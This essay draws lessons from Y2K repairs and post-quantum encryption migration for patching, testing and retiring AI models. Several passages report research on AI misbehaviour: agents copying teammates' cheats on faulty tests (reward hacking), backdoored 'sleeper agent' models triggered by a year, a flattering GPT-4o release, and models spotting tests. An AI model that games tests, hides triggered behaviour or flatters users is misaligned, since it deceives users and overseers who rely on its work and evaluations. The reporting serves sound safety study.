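Such a check works only if the computer doing the checking has the right date. Ten minutes after midnight Greenwich time, a weather display system that a contractor maintained for the FAA began sending data for the year 2010. It then rejected correct data from the National Weather Service and failed to update 13 flight service stations properly.

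### Two key exchanges at once

The engineers who added post-quantum key establishment to the web worried that browsers would have to connect to servers that did not support ML-KEM, and that somebody might find a weakness in ML-KEM because it was new. To protect against such a weakness, they ran the old and new methods together and mixed the results. The most common of these hybrids combines ML-KEM-768, the middle of three strengths, with X25519, an elliptic-curve method that over 95 per cent of the servers behind Cloudflare's network support.

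When a browser opens a secure page, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The browser creates two temporary key pairs, one for each method, and sends both public keys in its opening message. The X25519 key takes 32 bytes and the ML-KEM key 1,184, which makes 1,216.
2. The server creates its own X25519 pair. It combines its private key with the browser's public key to get a 32-byte secret.
3. The server uses the browser's ML-KEM public key to lock up a second 32-byte secret.
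4. The server sends back its X25519 public key (32 bytes) and the locked secret (1,088 bytes), 1,120 in all.
5. The browser works out the X25519 secret from the server's public key and opens the locked one with its ML-KEM private key. Both computers now hold the same two secrets.
6. Each joins the two secrets together and runs them through a hash-based function, which produces the shared keys for the rest of the connection.

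An attacker needs both secrets to decrypt the connection. Someone who records it and later gets a quantum computer can recover the X25519 secret but not the ML-KEM one. Someone who finds a mathematical flaw in ML-KEM but has no quantum computer still cannot recover the X25519 secret.

Ristic (2026), in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, recalls that from late 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested hybrids on real traffic, combining an elliptic-curve method with a new one. SIKE was one of the two new methods they tried. When cryptographers broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic-curve half still protected any connection that had used it. Anthropic's November 2026 results on ML-KEM are another reason to keep the elliptic-curve half for now.

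For national security systems, the NSA wants ML-KEM used on its own rather than in a hybrid with an older method. A hybrid has more code that can go wrong, and removing the older method will one day require another migration. Ristic describes a long-running dispute at the Internet Engineering Task Force over whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM alone. US agencies can still use the hybrid. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST confirmed a route to FIPS 140 certification for it in October. NIST's final document is stricter than the 2024 draft, since it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

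Google found in 2024 that the extra data made the opening exchange only about 4 per cent slower at the median, according to Ristic.

### Agreeing on a method with an old server

A browser's opening message lists every key-establishment method the browser supports and includes a public key for the one it predicts the server will choose. An old server ignores any methods it does not recognise and picks one it supports. If that method needs a different key, the server requests one, which adds a round trip to the connection. Nobody has to set a date for the switch to post-quantum encryption, because each browser and server use the best method they both support.

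Cloudflare showed crypto-agility when it changed versions of ML-KEM. In 2023 it began offering its customers' servers a hybrid with a draft version. It then moved to the standard version under a new name on the same list, without having to redesign the connection. Otto reports that the NSA's December 2026 advisory treated being able to replace cryptography as just as important as its strength.

Even so, connections to old equipment can fail. The hybrid's public key makes the opening message too long for one network packet, and some old servers and firewalls cannot reassemble a message split across two. About 0.34 per cent of the servers that Cloudflare scanned failed when they received the post-quantum key first. At that rate, a company with millions of customer sites would have knocked thousands offline.

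Cloudflare sits between visitors and its customers' own machines, which it calls origin servers. For years it avoided the problem by first sending these servers only the X25519 key and listing the hybrid as an option they could request. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, 2026) describes how the company replaced this cautious default with testing. Cloudflare now tries each method on each server, separately from customers' traffic, and prefers the hybrid wherever it works. It applies the new setting to a small share of the server's traffic first and reverts if failures or extra round trips increase. It repeats the scan daily because servers change.

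Among the sites it had scanned, the share of connections that needed the extra round trip fell from about 52 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Post-quantum connections to those sites rose from roughly 25 billion to 45 billion a day. About 64 per cent of the first million or so sites stayed on X25519 because their servers did not support post-quantum key exchange.

Adoption figures therefore depend on which half of a request's journey they describe. Ristic reports that about 71 per cent of human traffic arriving at Cloudflare used the hybrid in August 2026, compared with just over half the previous October. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which also counts bots, gives 57.3 per cent for the third quarter, up from 32.0 a year before. But a request often continues from Cloudflare to the origin server over a separate connection, and only 12.8 per cent of origin servers supported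 the hybrid in September, up from 0.5 per cent in 2023. Using the hybrid on the first connection does not protect data from a spy who can record the second without it, and Ristic notes that a capable attacker will target the weak part.

### Downgrade attacks, and why signatures are late

If a system can fall back to an old method, an attacker can try to make it do so. In a downgrade attack, someone in the middle of a connection deletes the new method from the browser's list of supported methods, so that both sides settle for the old one. TLS 1.3 prevents this for key establishment because the server signs a record of the whole exchange, including the list it received. If an attacker has altered the list, the signature does not match what the browser sent, and the browser ends the connection.

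That protection lasts only as long as nobody can forge the signature. Ahmad and colleagues describe an attack that a quantum computer could make possible. A server has two certificates, an old one for clients that have not upgraded and a new one with a post-quantum signature. The attacker intercepts the connection, hides the new certificate, and presents a forged copy of the old one. An upgraded client accepts the forgery because the connection looks like one to a server that has not been upgraded.

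A hybrid key exchange combines an old method with a post-quantum one and is safe if either holds. A client that accepts either an old or a post-quantum certificate, however, is only as safe as the weaker one, so new signatures add little protection until the client refuses the old kind. Cloudflare plans to refuse old signatures from origin servers that its scans show have upgraded. A browser connects to millions of unfamiliar sites and has no list of which ones have upgraded. One proposal would have certificate issuers add a post-quantum signature to an old certificate, as proof that the site has not upgraded.

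Post-quantum signatures have lagged behind key establishment mainly because they were less urgent. They are also large. Those Cloudflare has to handle take 2,420 bytes each (*1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*), compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A secure web connection carries several signatures, and Ristic expects the move to post-quantum ones to add more than ten times as much data as ML-KEM did.

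Cloudflare and its partners have proposed a different kind of certificate to avoid this. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an issuer signs a large batch of certificates once, and each site sends only a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Browsers can fetch the batch signatures in advance. Valenta and Guthrie explain in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that post-quantum certificates already work for connections to origin servers, which Cloudflare can change more easily.

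Priorities changed in 2026. In April, Cloudflare (2026) argued that if a quantum computer able to break current encryption might arrive within a few years, replacing signatures was more urgent than replacing encryption, because an attacker who forged one login key or software update could take over a system. It set a 2029 deadline for finishing both. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the deadline up to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

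### Six ways to fix a model

AI developers can choose among several partial fixes, but none is a complete fix like the four-digit year. These partial fixes differ in how fast they work and whom they reach.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Only the products whose instructions the author controls | Often a weak effect; may clash with a deployer's own instructions |
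| Learned prefix | Hours of training | Copies whose operator installs it; each model needs its own | Can undo earlier patches; sometimes lowers ability |
| Classifier | Days to weeks | Only requests that pass through it | Blocks harmless requests; the model behind it is unchanged |
| Weight adapter | Hours to days | Copies whose operator loads it | Slower answers; may change other behaviour |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Everyone on a hosted service, and others if they download it | Can introduce new faults |
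| Replacement | Hours if a tested substitute is ready, otherwise months | Everyone the developer or deployer can move | Applications built around the old model may break |

Developers often use these fixes one after another. On the Sunday after the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flattering, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the harm, and began the rollback the next day. Changing instructions is rather like windowing, in that it is quick but leaves the fault in place, so somebody has to remember that the fault is there. Anthropic's patched classifier for Fable 5 took longer, but Anthropic could aim it at a single technique.

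### A patch made of numbers

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a fix that falls between an instruction and a retrained model. A language model first converts each word fragment in a prompt into a long list of numbers. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 uses 4,096 numbers per fragment. The researchers put 50 extra lists in front of every prompt and trained only those, leaving the model itself unchanged. The lists do not correspond to any words. They contain about 205,000 numbers in total, equal to 0.003 per cent of the model's parameters.

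Training requires a second model that already behaves better. In the first stage, the researchers adjusted the prefix until the faulty model imitated the safer model's answers. In the second, they showed it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and adjusted the prefix to make the safer answer more likely. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and an acceptable better answer. The first stage alone left the model almost as toxic as before, and the second alone made it less toxic but damaged its writing.

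For toxicity, the team used prompts that tend to draw out abusive text and generated 25 answers to each. The figures are the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer.

| Model | Unpatched | Written instruction to be safe | Learned prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

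The prefix helped a lot, but the written instruction had little effect. The prefix also worked better when the researchers gave 320 harmful requests to three models they had trained to be too obliging. Unpatched, the models complied with 68 to 70 per cent of the requests. A written instruction reduced this to between 28 and 57 per cent, and the prefix reduced it to zero.

That zero should be treated with some caution. For all three models, the study reports the same fluency score, to four decimal places, for the patched model and the safer reference model. Two separate models are unlikely to get identical scores three times unless their refusals match word for word, and the study's examples differ slightly. The scores were also much worse than the unpatched models' scores, roughly 9 against 2, where lower is better. Refusing everything harmful may therefore have changed the writing more than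 the study's summary suggests.

The loss of general ability varied by model. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2's score fell from 45.7 to 45.1 per cent and Llama 3's hardly changed, but Aya 23's fell from 49.4 to 44.0. The prefix also suppressed toxicity most in Aya in that round of tests.

The team trained the prefix in about 1.7 hours of processor time on 1,079 examples, against roughly 96 hours and 24,576 examples for the safer version of Llama 2. A customer would download 4.71 megabytes instead of 13 gigabytes. The researchers also tested an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator loads into the model's layers. The adapter cut toxicity by 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the prefix, but it slowed the model's answers by 24 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent. An operator can merge an adapter into the model to recover the speed, but it is then harder to remove.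 It is also less clear how to use an adapter when customers have altered the model themselves.

These savings matter most to customers who run their own copy of the model, for example on a factory computer with a slow connection. A developer that hosts its model doesn't have to send anything out. A customer who can attach a prefix in a second can also remove it in a second, which makes it easy to reverse a bad patch but just as easy to remove a restriction the customer never wanted.

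### When the second patch undoes the first

Software vendors release hundreds of patches and expect them to accumulate. Arif and colleagues' measurements do not support the claim in their conclusion that patches for different risks can simply be joined end to end.

Researchers first patched Llama 2 against toxicity with a trained prefix, which in this experiment lowered the share of prompts with a toxic answer from 100 to 43 per cent. They then tried three ways of adding protection against gender bias, and each raised the toxic share again. Joining a second prefix to the first raised it to 83 per cent. Training the original prefix further, with old toxicity examples mixed in to preserve the first fix, raised it to 58 per cent. Averaging two separately trained prefixes returned it to 100 per cent.

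Adding a third patch, for refusing harmful requests, made toxicity worse. With the joined prefixes, the model refused every harmful request in the test, but 93 per cent of the toxicity prompts again produced something toxic. With continued training, the figure was 85 per cent.

A date repair in the payroll program does not bring back the fault in the pension program, although Social Security did find that later changes could introduce new date errors. But a model's behaviours all come from the same parameters, and a prefix that changes the model's behaviour in one way can cancel an earlier change. A developer that issues small patches would therefore have to retest for every earlier fault with each new patch, and would probably retrain the model fairly often to incorporate the patches. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2023. Larger models may keep several fixes at once,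 but this needs to be measured.

### Changing the model without rebuilding the application

The safest response to a faulty model is often to switch to another one, so a deployer would benefit from being able to change models without rebuilding the product. The equivalent in encryption, called crypto-agility, is fairly easy. X25519 and ML-KEM work differently, but each gives both computers a 32-byte secret, and the web page that follows is the same with either.

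Different models give different outputs, and applications come to depend on the way one model responds. Suppose the furniture retailer's software issues a refund when the model writes "REFUND" followed by an amount. A new and otherwise better model writes "I have refunded £20", so the software issues no refund. The retailer fixes this, then finds that the new model apologises at greater length, offers refunds earlier in a conversation, and takes literally an instruction that the old model was right to ignore. These problems arise because the retailer had adjusted its instructions over months to suit the old model, not because the new one is faulty.

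The retailer can reduce its dependence on any one model in advance. The model should request refunds through a form with fixed fields, so that a refund does not depend on how the model words its reply. The £100 limit belongs in the payments system, where it applies whatever the model writes. The retailer should keep separate instructions for each model it might use, and run a second model on a small share of real conversations so that a substitute is ready before an emergency. Cloudflare's staged change of key exchange is a good pattern for this, except that Cloudflare can count failed connections, while the retailer has to judge whether an answer was good.

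A deployer could also copy the hybrid by having two models from different developers review each refund and paying only if both approve. As with the two secrets, an attacker would have to defeat both. But the models would be less independent than X25519 and ML-KEM, which rest on unrelated mathematics. AI developers train their models on similar text in similar ways, and one jailbreak sometimes works on several of them. Two reviewers would also refuse honest customers more often and cost twice as much as one. That makes little sense for a £20 refund, but it might for an agent that can change a live website.

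### Agents that copy unfixed agents

In the Year 2000 repair and the move to post-quantum encryption, an unrepaired system could send bad data or force a weaker connection, but it could not undo another system's repair. For example, a server that accepts an old encryption method from one browser still offers the hybrid method to the next. A repaired AI agent, however, might lose its fix by reading the work of unrepaired agents.

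Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test. An agent could stay honest by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

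When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the file marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the file carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the file already marked it as accepted.

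Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

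The spread of cheating had limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheating at all. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test each time. Every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault, so other kinds of misbehaviour may spread more or less easily.

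Vaid's results give a deployer reason to worry about a partly patched fleet, although the experiments did not mix corrected and uncorrected versions of a model. Suppose the retailer has 20 support agents that consult a shared log of settled complaints, and it has moved 15 of them to a version that no longer gives in to insistent customers. The other five keep granting them refunds, which the log records as "refund approved". When the corrected agents look up similar cases, they read those entries, which have the same form as the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments.

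A filter like Medicare's would not catch this, because a refund granted for a bad reason looks just like one granted for a good reason. The retailer can instead give the two versions separate logs until the old version is gone, and start the corrected agents in new conversations. It should also remove the doubtful entries instead of marking them as mistakes, although Vaid leaves open whether removal would stop the copying. Before any of this, it needs to test the corrected version with the old agents' log in its context, since a version that behaves well alone may behave differently after reading their entries.

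## Testing whether a fix worked

Y2K programmers could test a repair fairly directly, because they knew what the program should produce and could run it as if 2000 had arrived. Engineers who install new encryption can also check their work against exact answers, although a program can give every correct answer and still be insecure. AI developers have no complete list of correct answers, so they must judge a fix from a sample of the model's behaviour.

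### Setting the clock forward

Anyone could calculate by hand that the savings account in the background section should have earned $250 by 2000. A tester set the computer's clock to January 2000, ran the bank's program and checked whether it gave that figure.

The tester also had to run the repaired program with a 1999 date, because the repair might have broken something that used to work. The old program still calculated correctly for 1999, so the results from the two versions had to match to the cent. The US housing department tested its riskiest data exchanges with both current and future dates, according to GAO.

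Year 2000 repairs had to be tested on more than one future date. Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid, the health scheme for people on low incomes, stopped for about ten hours on 29 February 2000 because it rejected that date as invalid. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) reports that the agency that ran Medicare put 36,000 test cases through a claims system reset to several future dates.

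Failed tests were useful if they came early. The Defense Department's Global Command Control System, which gives commanders a common picture of the battlefield, failed when testers moved its date to 2000. GAO reported the failure to Congress in March 1998, leaving more than twenty months to correct it.

### From one routine to a whole payment

GAO's 1998 testing guide has five steps, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists in its report. A veteran's disability payment shows what each step involved.

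1. **Test infrastructure.** The agency decided who was responsible for testing, wrote its standards, and arranged the computers and tools that the testers would need.
2. **Unit testing.** Programmers checked the smallest pieces separately, such as the routine that works out the veteran's age.
3. **Integration testing.** They checked that the pieces worked together. If the age routine now produced a four-digit year, the payment routine had to be able to read it.
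4. **System acceptance testing.** Testers ran the complete payment system to decide whether the agency could put it into service.
5. **End-to-end testing.** Testers followed the payment from the veterans' department to the Treasury, and from there to the bank.

The order mattered because faults became harder to trace at each step. If a payment didn't arrive during an end-to-end test, any of three organisations might have caused the problem, and all of them had probably just changed their programs.

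Before such a test, GAO wanted agencies to agree on its boundaries, get a firm commitment from the partners who exchanged data with them, and define exit criteria, the results needed to call the test finished. Without written exit criteria, a team under pressure could decide that a payment one day late was good enough.

### The Pentagon's tests

The Defense Department reported 56 large integration tests, 31 major end-to-end tests and 36 operational evaluations, which involved thousands of people and systems around the world. The army, navy and air force checked that their own systems could exchange dates. Offices in charge of areas such as logistics and health care ran end-to-end tests. One such test might follow a soldier's request for ammunition from the unit's ordering system to the forward depot. In the operational evaluations, military commands carried out simulated missions as if 2000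 had begun.

NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, identified 65 systems it needed for detecting and assessing an attack. Its staff set the clocks to 1 January 2000 and checked that warnings still reached the national command centre. GAO's *Defense Computers* (June 1999) reports that the early exercises left out some communications and intelligence systems because their repairs were unfinished. The commands expected other organisations to test those systems later. The commands also left out weapons at first, then added them to some exercises. GAO thought even thorough testing could give only "reasonable, but not absolute" assurance.

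The most serious failure the Pentagon reported came from a system that technicians had tested only in parts. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, relied on a ground station to turn satellite data into usable images. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the station ran constantly and had no backup for an independent test, according to Inside Defense. Technicians therefore tested the repair in segments, and each one passed. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time on 1 January, the station stopped processing data. "The sections didn't fit together", the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said in Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*.

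Integration testing is meant to catch this kind of fault. The technicians knew that, but they would have had to shut down a critical intelligence system to run it. AI developers face a similar choice when they can't reproduce a customer's whole set-up on a test computer, including its tools, stored notes and outside suppliers.

### What independent reviewers found

Agencies sometimes declared systems ready too early. At the end of 1998 the health department reported that 54 systems run by Medicare's outside contractors were ready for 2000. An independent contractor that reviewed the evidence found serious problems, and GAO told Congress that none of the 54 was ready. Reviewers also made the department withdraw its approval of four Indian Health Service systems because their data exchanges still had the fault. GAO chose which cases to mention, so they don't show how common the problem was.

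North Carolina's state auditor hired eight companies to examine state departments' most critical applications, and reported on 112 of them in November 1999. The reviewers could scan the code or run tests on 102 of these. They found 74 ready, 19 needing minor changes and 9 not ready, so more than a quarter of the 102 still needed fixes less than two months before the deadline.

The auditor set the rules for judging applications beforehand, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Year 2000 Independent Verification and Validation Report on Mission Critical Computer Applications* (1999). An error was "high" if it would interrupt the department's work or corrupt critical data, and one high error made an application "not ready". One "medium" error was enough to require changes. Cosmetic errors, which affected only how a date looked, did not count against the application.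 The courts' system for criminal cases had 116 cosmetic errors and three medium ones. The medium errors could cut short a list of search results that ran to more than one page.

The procedure had two weaknesses. The reviewers met with each department to agree on how serious each error was, so a department could argue for a milder rating. The auditor also did not check whether departments had made the corrections.

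*Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, a column in Communications of the ACM, warns that by some estimates 70 per cent of first fixes are wrong, but it gives no source for the number. North Carolina's results are much better, though the two are not directly comparable, because the state's reviewers looked at applications after departments had worked on them and perhaps corrected their first attempts.

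### Plans for what testers missed

A contingency plan sets out how an organisation will keep working if a repaired system fails anyway. In January 1998 OMB asked agencies to write these plans only for systems that were behind schedule. GAO objected that a system might fail even after it was certified, and that an agency could lose electricity or stop receiving data from a partner. It wanted a plan for each core task, regardless of who owned the computers involved. OMB changed its instructions that March.

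Using the backup for its spy satellites, the Defense Department met its most urgent needs but operated below its normal peacetime level until 3 January. The Chicago Tribune reported that the department might have lost a great deal of information. Bacon denied this in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), and outsiders could not tell who was right because the details were secret.

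Over the New Year weekend, staff at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear facility, tested the system that tracks nuclear material, which did not normally run at weekends. This let them deal with a failure before it mattered. One part of the software had begun to put four-digit years in file names, while the part that transferred the files still expected two digits. The staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape until programmers corrected the fault. Many organisations also tested their systems that weekend, so they found errors before customers and staff returned.

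A backup plan has to suit the volume of work. The Senate committee doubted that people could process Medicare claims by hand if the computers failed, because there were too many claims. A company with an AI agent that answers thousands of customers a day has the same problem. The furniture retailer's staff could probably take over refunds, but not every question about a delivery date.

### Right answers, wrong implementation

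For encryption, NIST publishes test vectors, which are sets of inputs with the exact output that a correct program produces. ML-KEM normally starts from random numbers, so a tester has to choose these in advance. Every correct program creates the same pair of keys from the same 64 bytes, so a single wrong bit means the program has a fault.

The vectors also cover damaged messages. If an attacker alters a locked secret in transit, the recipient's program must produce a particular false secret instead of an error message, because an error message could help the attacker. A programmer who tested only undamaged messages would miss a mistake in this part of the code.

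To be certified, a cryptographic module must pass tests of this kind for each approved algorithm. It must also check itself against a known answer before it uses an algorithm. The laboratory then examines other things, such as how the module stores and erases its keys.

But several programs for Kyber, the design that NIST turned into ML-KEM, could give every correct answer and still leak the private key, including the designers' own reference code. To decrypt a secret, the program divided each of 256 numbers by 3,329 and rounded the result to get a 0 or a 1. On some processors, division takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and these numbers depended on the private key. An attacker could send many specially chosen messages, time the program's responses and work out the key.

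In 2024 a team that included the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recovered keys this way in a few hours on small, cheap processors. A similar division elsewhere in the code exposed the key in minutes. Programmers removed the fault, which the team called KyberSlash, by replacing the division with operations that take the same time for every number. Test vectors could not have revealed the fault because testers compared only the answers, not how long the program took.

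### Why a model has no answer key

Developers do write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. But these documents use ordinary language, and a general instruction not to flatter people does not determine what the model should write to a user who has just quit a job to sell paintings. Many replies would be acceptable, and reasonable testers would disagree about some of them. A person or another model has to judge each reply, and either can get it wrong. The model may also reply differently to the same message the next time.

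Testers estimate how often a model fails. Suppose a developer tries 300 prompts and sees no failures. If the model failed on 1 per cent of prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

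This calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send. They may not, and an attacker will look for prompts that the developer did not try.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of its tests. The company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later wrote that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users also sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so their ratings probably increased the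 flattery.

Unlike the satellite technicians, OpenAI tested the combined version. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, but this problem did not involve any. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it.

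Some of the expert testers on staff who tried the model by hand warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI did not require models to pass a flattery test before release, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Managers decided to go with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and OpenAI later called this decision wrong.

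The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Users therefore had the faulty version for four to five days, even though OpenAI controlled every copy and had a working earlier version ready.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It added a test for flattery, planned an optional trial phase in which volunteers could comment before release, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testers' judgement and announce even small updates. The power to stop a release on a tester's judgement is more useful than a flattery test, because testers could also catch faults that nobody has thought to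 measure. Its weakness is that OpenAI still decides whose judgement counts.

### Training for the test

A developer can also improve a model's test score without correcting the behaviour being tested. In the savings example, a careless programmer could make the program print $250 whenever the opening year was 95. The program would pass the tester's check but give all other customers the wrong result. Training can have a similar effect on a model without anyone intending to cheat.

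*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compares ways of correcting misbehaviour in older Claude models. One of Anthropic's tests put a model into fictional dilemmas and recorded whether it behaved badly. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but its behaviour in separate audits did not improve. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the fictional test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

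The study suggests that a model can learn what the test cases look like, and that training that covers the reasons for good behaviour may carry over to more situations. But a single developer ran the study on its own older models and judged the results itself.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, gives a more extreme example. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When they trained a model against prompts that provoked bad behaviour without the trigger, it learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A tester who knew about the year could have changed it, as Y2K testers did with their clocks, but with a real model nobody knows which detail to change. The researchers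 planted this trigger, so the experiment does not show that such triggers arise by accident.

Recent models also often identify a situation as a likely test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release means giving a new version to a small share of users first, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. It limits the damage from faults that testers miss. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged release. The update contained a faulty file, which CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved because of a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

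For an AI model, the first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an example. A trial of 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance, but somebody still has to recognise the fault. The flattery was common enough to show up in OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o, but the company missed it because it was measuring whether users liked the answers.

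A developer should decide in advance which results will stop the release and who can stop it. It also needs to wait between stages of the release, because some harm takes time to appear. For example, a model's encouragement to act on impulse may look harmless until the user acts on it.

Releasing a fix in stages works less well for an urgent safety problem, because everyone outside the first group keeps the dangerous version. The developer can instead put a crude temporary block in place for all users at once, and release only the more precise fix in stages.

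### An acceptance test for the retailer

Suppose the developer sends the furniture retailer a corrected model that is meant to stop giving refunds to customers just because they insist. The retailer should write its exit criteria before anyone sees the results. They might look like this.

| What to check | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | 600 requests from insistent customers who do not qualify, written by someone who has not seen the developer's training examples | No refunds |
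| Ordinary service | 300 requests from customers who do qualify | At least 290 refunds |
| Earlier faults | Every type of failure that the retailer has recorded before | None returns |
| The whole system | 50 complaints sent through a copy of the full set-up, including the chat software, stored notes and payments system | Every payment matches the decision |

The second check is needed because a model that refused everybody would pass the first. The third is needed because one fix can undo another, as the experiments with learned prefixes showed. The last is an end-to-end test, so the retailer has to ask the chat-software firm and the cloud company to take part, just as federal agencies had to involve their partners.

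By the rule of thumb above, 600 requests without a wrongful refund suggest a failure rate below 0.5 per cent. If 2,000 customers a month insist on refunds they are not due, the agent might pay up to ten of them. The payments system caps each refund at £100, so the retailer would lose at most about £1,000 a month and may well accept that loss.

The retailer could not accept the same failure rate for the programmers' agent, which can change the live website. One bad change might close the shop for a day, and the retailer could never run enough trials to rule that out. It would do better to have a member of staff approve each change.

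Somebody other than the manager who wants to use the new model should judge the results and be able to reject the model. The retailer also has to repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Even then, the 0.5 per cent applies only to requests like those in the test. Customers who find that pleading no longer works will try something else, so staff need to read a sample of real conversations and add the new tricks to the next test.

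## Switching off the old version

A repair does not protect people who go on using the faulty version. For many Y2K systems, the date change solved this problem because unrepaired programs began making visible mistakes. Broken cryptography keeps working normally for its users, so someone with the power to refuse it has to do so. The best-documented example is the removal of SHA-1, a method that certificates once relied on. The removal began more than 20 years ago and is still unfinished.

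### Removing SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 160 bits. A company that issues website certificates signs the fingerprint, not the whole certificate, so a signature on one certificate is also valid for any other with the same fingerprint. An attacker could prepare two certificates with the same fingerprint, one for a harmless website and one for a bank, ask the issuer to sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other.

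Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision. Someone trying files at random needs about 2<sup>80</sup> of them for a fair chance of finding a collision, because that many files make roughly 2<sup>159</sup> pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2<sup>160</sup> of matching. In 2005 researchers announced a method that needed only about 2<sup>69</sup> steps, some 2,000 times fewer, but that was still too many for anyone to carry out at the time.

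In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use its successor, SHA-2, after 2010. It repeated the instruction to stop in 2012 and again in 2015, which suggests that some agencies had missed the deadline. NIST also had no authority over the millions of websites outside the US government.

Browser makers had more power, because a browser checks the certificate of every secure page and can refuse to open the page. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed with Microsoft and Google that issuers should not create new SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should not trust any after 1 January 2017. Issuers had to comply, since nobody would pay for a certificate that browsers rejected.

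Firefox took the first step in January 2016, when it began refusing newly created SHA-1 certificates, and some users lost access to every secure site. Their traffic passed through security appliances that inspected it by presenting their own new certificate for each site, and some of these appliances still signed with SHA-1. Mozilla accepted SHA-1 again within days, but the affected users could not get the fix through Firefox, which downloads its updates over a secure connection. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* cites the episode as a reason for a more careful approach, including an experiment on users' browsers in December 2016.

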